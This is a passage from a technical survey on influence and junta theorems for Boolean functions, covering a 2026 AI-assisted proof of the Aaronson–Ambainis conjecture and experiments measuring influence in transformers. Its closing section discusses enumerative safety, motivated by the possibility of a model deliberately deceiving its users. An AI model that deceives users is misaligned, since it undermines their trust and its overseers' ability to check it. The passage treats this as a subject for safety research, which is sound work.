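The hard step is to show that $g$ takes such large values. If $g$ has a linear part $\ell$ made of many small terms, $\ell$ behaves like a Gaussian and is occasionally large, but the terms of higher degree might cancel it. Dinur and colleagues fix an input $x$ where $|\ell(x)|$ is large and average $g$ over noisy copies of $x$ that keep each bit with probability $\rho$. The average is a polynomial in $\rho$ of degree at most $k$, with linear coefficient $\ell(x)$. By a property of Chebyshev polynomials, its magnitude is at least $|\ell(x)|/(2k+2)$ for one of $k+2$ fixed values of $\rho$, so the higher terms cannot cancel the linear part at every one of these values. At that $\rho$, $|g|$ is large on a sizeable fraction of the noisy copies. The linear part must be about $k$ times larger than the target, which explains the $k^2$ in the exponent. If $g$ has little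 linear weight, a random restriction first moves weight from larger sets to single variables, which introduces the factor $\log k$.

Chebyshev polynomials also show that the condition is nearly the best possible. The Chebyshev polynomial $C_k$ stays between $-1$ and $1$ on the interval $[-1,1]$ and grows very quickly outside it. For odd $k$, let

$$g(x)=C_k\!\left(\frac{x_1+\dots+x_n}{10k\sqrt n}\right).$$

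This polynomial has degree $k$ and can exceed 1 only if the sum is more than $10k$ standard deviations from 0. This happens with probability at most $2e^{-50k^2}$. Setting the output to 0 on those inputs makes the function bounded and creates a tail of at most $e^{-ck^2}$, for a constant $c>0$. The total weight on single variables stays above a positive constant and is again split equally among them, so no small junta is close to the function.

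If $f$ is a polynomial of degree $d$, it has no tail above degree $d$, so the theorem applies for every $\varepsilon$. A bounded polynomial of degree $d$ is thus $\varepsilon$-close to a junta on $2^{O(d)}/\varepsilon^2$ variables. The exponential dependence on $d$ is again unavoidable because of the address function.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

The corollary also implies that some variable has influence at least of order $\mathrm{Var}[f]^2\,2^{-O(d)}$. If every influence were below the threshold in the proof, the junta would have no variables, and a constant would approximate $f$ with an error smaller than $\mathrm{Var}[f]$, which is impossible.

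For degree 1, a direct argument gives a much better bound. Let $f=c_0+\sum_ic_ix_i$. Since $f$ lies in $[-1,1]$, setting every $x_i$ to the sign of $c_i$, and then to the opposite sign, shows that $\sum_i|c_i|\leq1$. The variance $\sum_ic_i^2$ is therefore at most the largest $|c_i|$. The influence of $x_i$ is $c_i^2$, so some variable has influence at least $\mathrm{Var}[f]^2$. The average of $n$ bits attains equality. The argument fails for the unclipped sum because its output is unbounded.

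Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that the dependence on the degree is polynomial, meaning that some variable always has influence at least $(\mathrm{Var}[f]/d)^{O(1)}$. They were motivated by quantum computing, where the acceptance probability of an algorithm that makes $T$ queries to its input bits is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$ in those bits, with values between 0 and 1. For Boolean $f$, O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio proved in 2005 that some variable has influence at least $\mathrm{Var}[f]$ divided by the depth of the best decision tree for $f$. This depth is at most polynomial in the degree, so the conjecture holds for Boolean functions. But an acceptance probability need not be near 0 or 1, and for general bounded polynomials all known bounds remained exponential in $d$.

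In November 2026 Turturean (2026), in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, proved that every $f$ with values in $[-1,1]$ and degree at most $d\geq1$ has a variable with

$$\mathrm{Inf}_j[f]\;\geq\;\frac{\sqrt{15}}{500\,\pi^4}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f]^{5/2}}{d^6}.$$

The constant is about $7.95\times10^{-5}$. The average of $n$ bits shows that the exponent of the variance cannot be lower than 2, and majority shows that the bound must depend on the degree. Turturean leaves open whether $\mathrm{Var}[f]^2/d^4$ is also a lower bound, up to a constant.

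The theorem requires $f$ to be a low-degree polynomial, not just close to one. Smoothed majority is extremely close to a polynomial of degree 10, yet every influence of smoothed majority is below $0.17/n$. The polynomial itself takes values outside $[-1,1]$ on rare inputs, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem.

### Fractional certificates

A certificate for a Boolean function at an input $x$ is a set of variables whose values at $x$ are enough to determine the output. For an OR with $x_3$ on, the set $\{x_3\}$ is a certificate. A fractional certificate replaces the set with a non-negative weight $\lambda_x(i)$ on each variable, and the definition extends to real-valued functions. For every other input $y$, the weights must satisfy

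$$\sum_{i:\,x_i\neq y_i}\lambda_x(i)\;\geq\;|f(x)-f(y)|.$$

The cost of the certificate is the sum of its weights. When the cost is low, the output at $x$ can change a lot only if many variables change or a few with large weights do.

For majority with outputs 0 and 1, the total weight needed depends strongly on the input. If all 15 voters agree, eight must switch to change the outcome, so a weight of $\tfrac18$ on each voter is enough, for a total of about 1.9. If the vote splits 8 to 7, any of the eight in the majority can change the outcome alone, so each needs weight 1 and the total is 8.

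Agarwal and Ben-David proved that every input of a bounded polynomial of degree $d$ has a fractional certificate of total weight $O(d^2)$, and the proof of the conjecture uses the degree only through this bound. A simpler argument shows where the $d^2$ comes from. If we flip each variable whose flip alone would raise the output at $x$, independently with probability $t$, the average output is a polynomial $q(t)$ of degree at most $d$ that stays within $[-1,1]$ for $0\leq t\leq1$. Its slope at $t=0$ is the sum of the changes from the single flips, and is at most $2d^2$ by Markov's inequality for polynomials. The same bound holds for the flips that lower the output, so the absolute values of all the single-flip changes at $x$ add up to at most $4d^2$. A more elaborate version of this argument for groups of variables, combined with linear programming duality, produces the certificate's weights.

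### An influential variable from cheap certificates

The central new result concerns Boolean functions. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, call it the certificate-influence inequality. Let $g$ be a non-constant function with values 0 and 1, with a fractional certificate of cost $K_x$ at each input $x$. Then

$$\max_i\mathrm{Inf}_i[g]\;\geq\;4\;\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[g(x)=1]}{K_x}\right]\;\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[g(x)=0]}{K_x}\right],$$

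where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A dictator has certificates of cost 1 and attains equality.

In the tribes function with five tribes of three variables, the output is 1 when all the variables in some tribe equal 1, and those three variables form a certificate of size 3. Otherwise, one variable equal to 0 from each tribe gives a certificate of size 5. The inequality guarantees an influence of at least 0.067, and the true value is 0.147. With more and larger tribes, certificates for the output 1 stay short, of order $\log n$, while certificates for 0 have size at least of order $n/\log n$. A lower bound that was polynomial in the certificate size for the output 1 alone would therefore be far above the true influences. The tribes function thus refutes a one-sided bound of this kind that Lovett and Zhang conjectured in 2023 as a route to the Aaronson–Ambainis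 conjecture.

To prove the inequality, compare an input $x$ with output 1 and an input $y$ with output 0. Their overlap is the sum of $\lambda_x(i)\lambda_y(i)$ over the variables on which they differ. The main step shows that

$$I[g]\;\geq\;4\;\mathbb E_{x,y}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[g(x)=1,\;g(y)=0]}{\mathrm{overlap}(x,y)}\right].$$

Ordinary certificates for $x$ and $y$ must share a variable on which $x$ and $y$ differ, since otherwise some input would agree with both certificates and have both outputs. Their overlap is therefore at least 1, and the Poincaré inequality suffices. Fractional certificates can overlap much less. For majority, the overlap is about $4/n$ when $x$ and $y$ are opposite unanimous votes.

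Blanc and colleagues handle small overlaps with what they call a routing lemma. It assigns to each pair $(x,y)$ an input $z$ that also has output 1 and is close to $y$. On average over all pairs, $z$ and $y$ differ on at most $I[g]/4$ variables. We can also require $z$ to agree with $y$ on a chosen set $T$ of variables, provided that $x$ and $y$ differ on every variable in $T$ and that flipping any subset of $T$ at $x$ leaves the output at 1.

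Let $\tau$ be the overlap of $x$ and $y$, and let $T$ contain the variables where they differ and $\lambda_y(i)>\tau$. The total weight $\lambda_x(T)$ is below 1, so flips within $T$ cannot change the output at $x$, and $T$ is a permitted choice. The inputs $z$ and $y$ differ only on variables with $\lambda_y(i)\leq\tau$. Their outputs differ, so these weights sum to at least 1, and there must be at least $1/\tau$ such variables. The average of $1/\tau$ over the pairs is therefore at most $I[g]/4$, as claimed. The routing lemma bounds the disagreement on each variable separately by a quarter of its influence, so the inequality also has a version with weights on the variables. A suitable choice of these weights turns the bound on total influence into a bound on the largest influence.

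Without the set $T$, the routing lemma has a short proof. The proof only needs to consider opposite corners of the cube, since every pair $(x,y)$ consists of opposite corners of a smaller cube. Let $A$ be the set of inputs with output 1. Each route starts at a point in $A$ and flips the variables in order, skipping any flip that would leave $A$. Every step permutes the points of $A$, so the number of starting points whose routes skip variable $i$ equals the number of points in $A$ where flipping $x_i$ changes the output, which is proportional to the influence of $x_i$.

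This argument fails when $z$ must agree with $y$ on $T$, so the known proof uses determinants instead. The determinant of a matrix with a row and a column for each point of $A$ is a signed sum over all permutations of $A$. With suitable entries, each permutation contributes a product of formal variables whose exponents count the skipped flips in each direction. Setting the forbidden entries to 0 leaves only permutations that respect the sets $T$. The determinants before and after this change have the same minimal terms, where a term is minimal if no other term has exponents that are all as small or smaller. Every minimal term has exponents within the limits set by the influences, so a suitable permutation exists.

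### Thresholds

The inequality applies only to Boolean functions, so the proof turns the real-valued $f$ into one by asking whether its value exceeds a threshold $t$. Let $f_t(x)$ be 1 if $f(x)>t$ and 0 otherwise. If $f_t(x)\neq f_t(y)$, then $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ lie on opposite sides of $t$, and so $|f(x)-f(y)|\geq|f(x)-t|$. Dividing the weights $\lambda_x$ by $|f(x)-t|$ therefore gives a certificate for $f_t$. If the original certificates cost at most $K$, then

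$$\max_i\mathrm{Inf}_i[f_t]\;\geq\;\frac4{K^2}\;\mathbb E\big[\max(f-t,0)\big]\;\mathbb E\big[\max(t-f,0)\big].$$

Inputs whose value is close to $t$ have very large certificates for $f_t$. The inequality averages the reciprocals of the certificate sizes, so these inputs add little to the average but do not weaken the bound. A bound based on the largest certificate size, which already followed from the 2005 theorem on decision trees, would be useless here.

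For $t$ near the mean of $f$, both averages on the right are at least of order $\mathrm{Var}[f]$. With $K=O(d^2)$, some variable has influence at least of order $\mathrm{Var}[f]^2/d^4$ on $f_t$. It remains to show that a variable also has influence on $f$ itself. A flip can move the output across $t$ only if the output lies within $\theta$ of $t$ or the flip changes it by more than $\theta$. For a random $t$ near the mean, the first event has probability at most of order $\theta/\mathrm{Var}[f]$. The second has probability at most of order $\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]/\theta^2$. Choosing $\theta$ of order $\mathrm{Var}[f]^3/d^4$, small enough that the first event accounts for only part of the bound, gives

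$$\max_i\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]\;\geq\;c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f]^8}{d^{12}}.$$

Blanc and colleagues prove this version. Turturean gets better exponents by integrating over all thresholds instead of choosing one. A flip that changes the output from 0.2 to 0.5 crosses exactly the thresholds between these values, so integrating a variable's influence on $f_t$ over all $t$ gives the average absolute change in $f$ when that variable is flipped. This gives a variable whose flip changes the output by at least $\mathrm{Var}[f]^{3/2}/(6K^2)$ on average.

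But influence is an average of squares, and squaring this bound would give a weaker result than necessary. Turturean first averages $f$ over all variables whose influence is small compared with their average absolute change, which removes at most two fifths of the variance. The variable found in the averaged function cannot be one of those averaged out, so its influence is also large, and the exponents become $\tfrac52$ and 6.

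### The standing of the proof

AI models produced the mathematics. Turturean, who works at the company Physical Superintelligence, chose the problem and built the system in which instances of a non-public Anthropic model searched the literature, proposed ideas and tested them. The first complete proof came on the third day of the run. Its bound had much weaker exponents, $\mathrm{Var}[f]^8/d^{12}$, and a constant of about $10^{-13}$. The system then improved this result twice.

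There is strong evidence that the theorem is correct. Turturean reports that the Lean proof assistant has checked a formal version of the complete proof, so an error is unlikely unless the formal statement differs from the intended one. Blanc and colleagues, four researchers at MIT and Stanford, worked through the argument and published their own shorter account on 10 November. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson wrote that he does not fully understand the proof but considers it correct. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) also derives an influential variable for bounded polynomials, by a different route. It applies a theorem on partial functions and then an inequality that follows from the 2005 work on decision trees.

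The proof had not yet been peer reviewed when it was announced on 6 November, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*. Blanc and colleagues do not intend to submit their account to a journal or conference. Some caution is natural because an earlier attempt, announced in 2019, had to be withdrawn, but that attempt had no machine-checked proof.

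### Reading one variable at a time

After an algorithm reads an influential variable of $f$ and fixes its value, the theorem applies again because the function of the remaining variables is still bounded and has degree at most $d$. The algorithm can therefore predict $f(x)$ by repeatedly reading the most influential variable and fixing it at its value in $x$, until the remaining function has variance at most some target $v$. It then predicts that function's mean, with mean squared error at most $v$.

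The number of reads stays small because each one uses up total influence. As for Boolean functions, the total influence is at most the degree $d$. Reading a variable lowers the total influence, on average over the variable's two values, by exactly its influence. While the variance exceeds $v$, the theorem guarantees an influence of at least $c\,v^{5/2}/d^6$. The average number of reads is therefore at most

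$$\frac{d^7}{c\,v^{5/2}},$$

which is polynomial in $d$ and $1/v$ and does not depend on $n$.

The result is a short list of variables for each input, and the list can differ from one input to another. On the address function with 20 address bits, for example, the procedure first reads the address bits, because they have the largest influence, and then reads the data bit they select. It stops after 21 reads on every input, but across all inputs it reads more than a million different variables. In general, a procedure that makes at most $R$ reads can involve up to $2^R-1$ variables, one for each point at which it might choose what to read next. Polynomially many reads are therefore compatible with the exponentially long lists of variables in the 2006 theorem.

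The bound is on the number of reads, not on computing time. Choosing the next variable requires knowing the influences of the remaining function, and calculating them may be very slow even with a complete description of $f$.

With this procedure, a classical algorithm can estimate the acceptance probability of any $T$-query quantum algorithm to within $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, using at most $(4T)^8\varepsilon^{-14}\delta^{-8}$ queries by Turturean's bound. Exponential quantum savings in queries for decision problems therefore require inputs with special structure, such as the periodic inputs in Shor's factoring algorithm. The same is not true of search problems, since Yamakawa and Zhandry have found one with an exponential quantum advantage on random inputs.

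The theorem also holds for $p$-biased bits with a fixed $p$ between 0 and 1, and for inputs with a fixed proportion of bits set to 1. This follows because *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (Girish, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) had shown in September that the conjecture for each of these distributions is equivalent to the conjecture for fair bits. The equivalence does not cover a $p$ that shrinks as $n$ grows.

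### The size of the guaranteed influence

Turturean's theorem gives a weak bound for small degrees. For a polynomial of degree 2 with variance 0.5 in a million variables, it guarantees a variable with influence at least $2.2\times10^{-7}$. The Poincaré inequality, which also holds for real-valued functions, already guarantees $\mathrm{Var}[f]/n=5\times10^{-7}$. Turturean notes that better constants from earlier work by others would multiply his bound by 8. This would raise it to $1.8\times10^{-6}$, above the Poincaré bound, but an older exponential bound by Defant, Mastyło and Pérez, $\mathrm{Var}[f]^2/(d^4e^{4d})$, is three times larger for this degree. The table compares the bounds for variance 0.5. The last column shows how many variables a function must have before the improved bound exceeds $\mathrm{Var}[f]/n$.

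| Degree | Exponential bound | Turturean's theorem | With the better constants | Variables needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5.2\times10^{-6}$ | $2.2\times10^{-7}$ | $1.8\times10^{-6}$ | 285,000 |
| 3 | $1.9\times10^{-8}$ | $1.9\times10^{-8}$ | $1.5\times10^{-7}$ | 3.2 million |
| 5 | $8.2\times10^{-13}$ | $9.0\times10^{-10}$ | $7.2\times10^{-9}$ | 69 million |
| 10 | $1.1\times10^{-22}$ | $1.4\times10^{-11}$ | $1.1\times10^{-10}$ | 4.4 billion |

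The polynomial bound is better from degree 3 on, and by degree 10 it is larger by a factor of about a trillion. The guaranteed limits on the number of reads are still too high to be practical. For degree 2 and a target variance of 0.01, the procedure is guaranteed to make at most 160 billion reads on average, or 20 billion with the better constants. If the input has fewer variables than that, reading all of it takes fewer reads than the guarantee allows.

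## Influence measured in transformers, 2022 to 2026

The theorems assume low total influence or a small Fourier tail, and only measurements can show whether trained networks have either. The measured influences depend on the choice of variables and on the input distribution, so flipping bits in random strings, masking words in a film review and deleting directions from a network's activations give three unrelated sets of influences for the same network.

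### The low-sensitivity bias

The earliest measurements used the bits of uniformly random strings as variables. In 2022 Satwik Bhattamishra, Arkil Patel, Varun Kanade and Phil Blunsom found that transformers are more strongly biased towards functions of low total influence than LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time. According to Hahn and Rofin's summary of these experiments, transformers with random weights already have this bias. It also appears after training, in how a transformer extends a Boolean function to inputs outside its training set.

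Hahn and Rofin replicated the second finding with random Boolean functions of 10 bits, whose total influence is typically about 5. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, then computed the learned function's total influence on all 1,024. It was lower than the original function's, and lowest for the smallest training sets.

They also proved a theorem that helps to explain the bias. Let $T_\theta(x)$ be the output of a transformer with parameters $\theta$ on a string $x$ of $n$ bits. Its sharpness is the mean squared change in the output when the parameters move a distance $r$ in a random direction $\Delta$:

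$$\mathrm{Sharp}_{r,n}=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{\|\Delta\|=r}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

For a transformer with outputs $\pm1$, $\ell$ layers and activation vectors of length $d>12\ell$, the theorem states that

$$\lim_{r\to0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,\mathrm{Sharp}_{r,n}\;\geq\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{I[T_\theta]}{n}-\ell\,e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

If the outputs can take any value between $-1$ and $1$, the first term on the right is halved. The last term is negligible for wide networks.

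For parity, $I/n=1$, so on long enough inputs even a tiny change in the parameters causes a mean squared error of about 1, the same as that of a network that always outputs 0. For majority, $I/n$ is about $0.8/\sqrt n$, and for the function that returns the first bit it is $1/n$. Both tend to 0, so the theorem gives no lower bound on their sharpness.

The proof relies on layer normalisation, a step that divides each activation vector by its standard deviation. Flipping one bit in a long string of length $n$ typically changes the activations by only about $1/n$. To compute parity, the network must amplify this change greatly, which requires standard deviations very close to 0. Almost any random change in the parameters moves the standard deviations away from 0 and removes the amplification.

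In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 random bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first bit, and the average of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly grew. Parity became easy when the network output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step combines only the previous answer with one new bit, so its total influence is 2, and sharpness stayed low even at lengths of about 300. The complete computation still has total influence $n$, so a chain of low-influence steps can produce a function with the largest possible influence.

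### Low influence and learnability

A low average does not guarantee that a function is easy for a transformer. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look at the whole distribution of $s(x)$, the number of single flips that change the output at $x$. They choose the parameters at random from a bounded region and require the output to stay a fixed margin away from 0 on every input. For almost every choice of parameters, all sufficiently large lengths $n$ then have at least

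$$n^{(d-1)/(2\ell)-5}$$

strings with $s(x)=0$. Parity has no such string, but neither does the first-bit function, where flipping the first bit always changes the output. Almost no transformer therefore computes the first bit correctly at every length, although the function is a dictator with total influence 1. Majority has about $2^n$ such strings, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that a region of positive volume in parameter space computes it. A preference for insensitive strings is thus not a preference for juntas.

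The theorem gives little information about practical input lengths. With $d=4096$ and 32 layers, the size of a typical 7-billion-parameter model, the exponent is about 59. At lengths below about 535, $n^{59}$ exceeds the total number of strings, so the guarantee cannot hold. At $n=1{,}000$ it would cover only one string in $10^{124}$, which is compatible with almost any total influence.

These results assume that layer normalisation divides by the exact standard deviation. Real networks add a small positive term under the square root to avoid dividing by 0. Kövér and colleagues prove that a single flip then changes the output by at most a constant times $1/n$, so no such transformer can compute a non-constant function with a fixed margin at every length. But the constant may be very large. With an added term of $10^{-5}$ and 32 layers, their bound on the amplification alone is about $10^{80}$.

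The experiments show a stronger bias than the theorem requires. Under four standard schemes for choosing random weights, most strings had sensitivity close to 0. After training on strings of moderate length, transformers had the correct sensitivities for the first-bit and majority functions but not for parity.

### Noisy training data

The bias can also make a network learn the wrong function. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) labelled uniformly random strings correctly, then flipped each bit with probability $p$ before showing the strings to the network. They tested it on strings without errors. When the target was the majority of 3 or 5 bits among 20 to 50, the median transformer out of 300 runs did better than the best LSTM.

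Majority of an odd number of bits and parity are unusual, however, because the rule that best predicts the label from the noisy string is the function itself. For the majority of four bits, with ties counting as 1, the best rule at $p=0.32$, one of the settings in the experiments, is instead the OR of the four bits, because a single 1 in the noisy string makes it more likely than not that the original string had at least two. The OR has total influence 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the target, and is wrong on 4 of the 16 noiseless inputs. Transformers usually failed to learn the target in this case.

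Peters and colleagues found the same pattern for 3,200 random functions of 5 to 8 relevant bits. The best rule for noisy strings never had higher total influence than the target, and transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings while often failing on clean ones. To isolate the role of the bias, the researchers constructed a target whose accuracy on noisy strings almost equals that of a rule with much lower influence. Transformers learned the low-influence rule, but when the training objective included a term rewarding high total influence, the transformers learned the target, though only if the term's weight was in a narrow range.

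The best rule for noisy strings averages the target over errors in the variables the target uses, so it depends on no other variables. A network that learns this rule uses the right variables but computes the wrong function of them. Its low measured influence then reflects noise in the training data, and the target itself may be more sensitive.

Influence can also guide the design of a network. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, repeatedly select the most influential bits of the remaining error, fit a small logical circuit to them and convert the result into a network. They estimate influences from pairs of training strings that differ in one bit. Such pairs are rare in random data. A sample of 10,000 random 20-bit strings contains about 48 pairs for each bit, but for 40-bit strings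 the expected number is below 0.0001.

### Geometric influence of tokens

Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and convert each one into a vector called an embedding. There is no single flip for such an input. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, therefore use geometric influence, which Nathan Keller, Elchanan Mossel and Arnab Sen introduced in 2012. For a smooth function $f$ of $n$ real variables and an input distribution $\mu$, the influence of variable $i$ is the average size of the partial derivative, and the total is

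$$I^{\mathcal G}[f]=\sum_i\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Bouyrie proved a continuous counterpart of Friedgut's junta theorem for this quantity, under distributions that satisfy a hypercontractive inequality. The clipped sum was a counterexample for squared influences, but it is not one here, because this quantity uses the absolute value instead of the square. With independent Gaussian inputs, the total geometric influence of the clipped sum is about $0.68\sqrt n$, which grows with $n$.

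Haris and colleagues measured the geometric influence of each position in 256-token inputs to GPT-2, RoBERTa, Gemma-2B and, in an appendix, BERT. They recorded gradients with respect to the input embeddings, both for uniformly random tokens and for what they call the distribution the model learns. They do not say which output they differentiated or how many inputs they averaged over.

In every model, a few positions had much more influence than the rest, which Haris and colleagues call "junta-like" behaviour. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential. Haris and colleagues relate this in part to attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of a transformer's attention. Influence also varied between layers. One middle layer stood out in Gemma, and some layers in deep models had almost no influence on the output.

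Every token had non-zero influence, so the model is not an exact junta. This would be expected of almost any trained transformer in which all positions can affect the output, because the derivatives of a smooth function are rarely exactly 0 everywhere. Whether the model is close to a junta depends on the combined effect of the low-influence tokens, which these measurements do not determine.

The experiment differs from Bouyrie's theorem in two ways. Tokens in natural text depend on each other, and replacing a token can move its embedding far from the current one, whereas the gradient describes only infinitesimal changes. If the output barely changes near the current embedding, a token can have a small gradient even though replacing it would change the answer.

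### The comparison with Friedgut's bound

Haris and colleagues conclude from the concentration that Friedgut's bound is loose. In their account, the theorem allows up to 1,024 variables with at least a tenth of the total influence each, while they observed only 5 to 10. But influences add up to the total, so no function can have more than ten such variables. Their experiment had at most nine, because ten would leave no influence for the other tokens, and every token had some.

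Friedgut's bound $2^{CI/\varepsilon}$ equals $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ when $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=I/10$. It limits the size of a junta that approximates $f$ with error $\varepsilon$, rather than the number of variables above an influence threshold. Since the input has only 256 tokens, this bound would allow the junta to depend on all of them. With $C=1$, the bound is less than 256 only if $I/\varepsilon$ is below 8.

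The observation therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the theorem. It does show that influence is strongly concentrated, because a token with a tenth of the total has about 26 times the average. But five such tokens could still leave half of the total to the other 251, at 0.2% each. A direct test would keep the most influential tokens fixed, replace the others at random and measure how often the output changes as the number of fixed tokens grows.

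### Bounds on the Fourier tail

Haris and colleagues also give two bounds on the share of Fourier weight at degree 15 or above, again for 256 tokens, one from total influence and one from noise stability. The last column of the table is 15 times the total influence bound. If that bound is the standard one, $I/15$ for outputs with mean square 1, the column is the total influence divided by the mean square of the output.

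| Model | Bound from total influence | Bound from noise stability | Implied $I/\mathbb E[f^2]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.045 |
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.02 | 2.85 |
| Gemma | 0.043 | 0.0157 | 0.65 |

The implied value for GPT-2 limits the variance of the output to 4.5% of its mean square, by the Poincaré inequality. A constant would then approximate the output with a relative error of at most 4.5%, and the small tail would mainly reflect a large average. This bound treats the paper's entries as fractions. If they are percentages, as the paper labels them, the output is even closer to constant. Comparing the tail with the variance would be more informative for real-valued outputs.

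The formula behind the second bound contains a misprint in the main text. Suppose that $\mathrm{Stab}_\rho[f]\geq(1-\delta)\,\mathbb E[f^2]$ with $\delta<\varepsilon$. The lemma claims that the weight at degree $t$ and above is at most $\varepsilon\,\mathbb E[f^2]$ for every $t\geq\log_{1/\rho}(1-\delta/\varepsilon)$. This logarithm is negative, so the claim would cover $t=0$ and thus the entire weight, which is impossible for $\varepsilon<1$ unless $f$ is zero. The correct condition takes the inverse inside the logarithm:

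$$t\;\geq\;\log_{1/\rho}\frac1{1-\delta/\varepsilon}=\frac{\ln(1-\delta/\varepsilon)}{\ln\rho}.$$

The appendix proves this version. With $\rho=0.9$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, it gives $t\geq2.1$, while the misprinted formula gives $-2.1$.

Haris and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested their stability by replacing some of the tokens with uniformly random ones. Without an extra training term that rewarded noise stability, the models became increasingly unstable during training. The preference for low influence in small Boolean tasks therefore does not imply that a language model's influence falls as it learns.

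### Masking words at random

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) fixes one input, divides it into $n$ words or sentences, and replaces any chosen subset with a mask symbol. The model's output is then a real-valued function of $n$ bits, with one bit for whether each part is masked. If the masks are uniformly random, the bits are independent and fair, as Friedgut's theorem assumes.

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" alone turns a positive score into a negative one. Methods that assign a separate score to each word treat both "never" and "fails" as positive. The Fourier expansion can represent the double negative because it has a coefficient for the pair.

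Kang and colleagues report that such functions are sparse, with few large Fourier coefficients, and that these mostly belong to sets of fewer than five variables. If all the weight were on sets of at most five, the total influence would be at most five times the variance, however long the text. They tested DistilBERT, a small classifier, on film reviews, and the 3-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. The output was the positive-review score for the classifier and, for question answering, a measure of how likely the model was to give its original answer when shown the masked text.

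The algorithm chooses masks according to an error-correcting code, which lets it find large coefficients without checking every set. With the published settings, it needs about 38,000 runs of the model for 1,000 variables. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up, describes SPEX as the first robust method of this kind to work at that scale, whereas an earlier general framework could not handle more than about 20 variables.

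The finding about degree partly reflects the method, since the code is set to recover sets of up to about five variables. Predicting the output on 10,000 new random masks provides an independent check. If the recovered terms explain a fraction $R^2$ of the variance, all other terms together account for at most $1-R^2$. Kang and colleagues report up to 20% better reconstruction than with methods that score single words.

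Each result applies to a single text, and a different review has different influential words. The results also mostly describe text with many words hidden. A random mask hides about 500 words of a 1,000-word text and practically never leaves 90% visible. A set of terms that predicts the output well on such inputs may still mispredict it on the original text.

### Features inside a network

The experiment that comes closest to measuring influence among internal features is in Ma, Mei and Sala's *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026). They use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate a model's activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large learned collection. For each prompt, they select the 16 most active features at one layer and one token. They then keep or remove each feature with probability $\tfrac12$,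 leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and record a score for the model's behaviour.

Their main quantity is the share of the variance in this score that no sum of separate feature effects can explain. When each feature is included independently with probability 1/2, this share is exactly the Fourier weight on sets of two or more features, divided by the variance. They estimate it from 384 random subsets per prompt, 256 to fit the sum and 128 to test it. The main experiments cover six behaviours, such as copying and subject–verb agreement, in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

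Most of the shares were small, with a median of 0.022 for subject–verb agreement in Mistral. A function of 16 variables with this share has a total influence between 1.02 and 1.33 times its variance, because that share of the weight lies on sets of 2 to 16 features. Ma and colleagues also replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that span the same space and have the same sum. The median share rose to 0.12, which allows a total influence of up to 2.8 times the variance. The share rose in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, so total influence depends on which directions are treated as variables, even within the same part of the same network.

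Separate effects are not always enough to predict a combined effect. Factual recall had larger shares than copying or agreement in all three models. Ma and colleagues combined features to steer answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.59 when the predictions used only separate effects and 0.78 when they also included pairs.

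All 16 features can matter even when the share is small. For example, a sum of 16 equal effects has a share of 0 but depends equally on every feature. The experiment also varies only the top 16 features. No published study up to November 2026 appears to have measured the influence of every feature in such a collection on a model's behaviour. Fair coin tosses would be a poor input distribution for that measurement, because they would switch on half of the collection at once, whereas only a small fraction is active on any real input.

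## Would a low-influence behaviour of a network reduce to a short list of features?

Enumerative safety is a proposal to make a neural network safe by listing all of its features and checking that none of them leads to dangerous behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic set out the reasoning in 2022, while studying superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never, for instance, deliberately deceive its users. A complete list would allow statements about all features at once, and so cover dangers that nobody had thought to look for. The researchers did not expect to find a model without features for deception, because a model that represents the world has to represent deception too. A more realistic claim would be that such features play no part in certain computations.

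A complete list of a network's features might have millions of entries, far too many to examine in every combination. Junta theorems seem to offer a way to shorten the list. If switching a single feature rarely changes a dangerous behaviour, and if such a behaviour depends on only a few features, then we would only have to examine those few.

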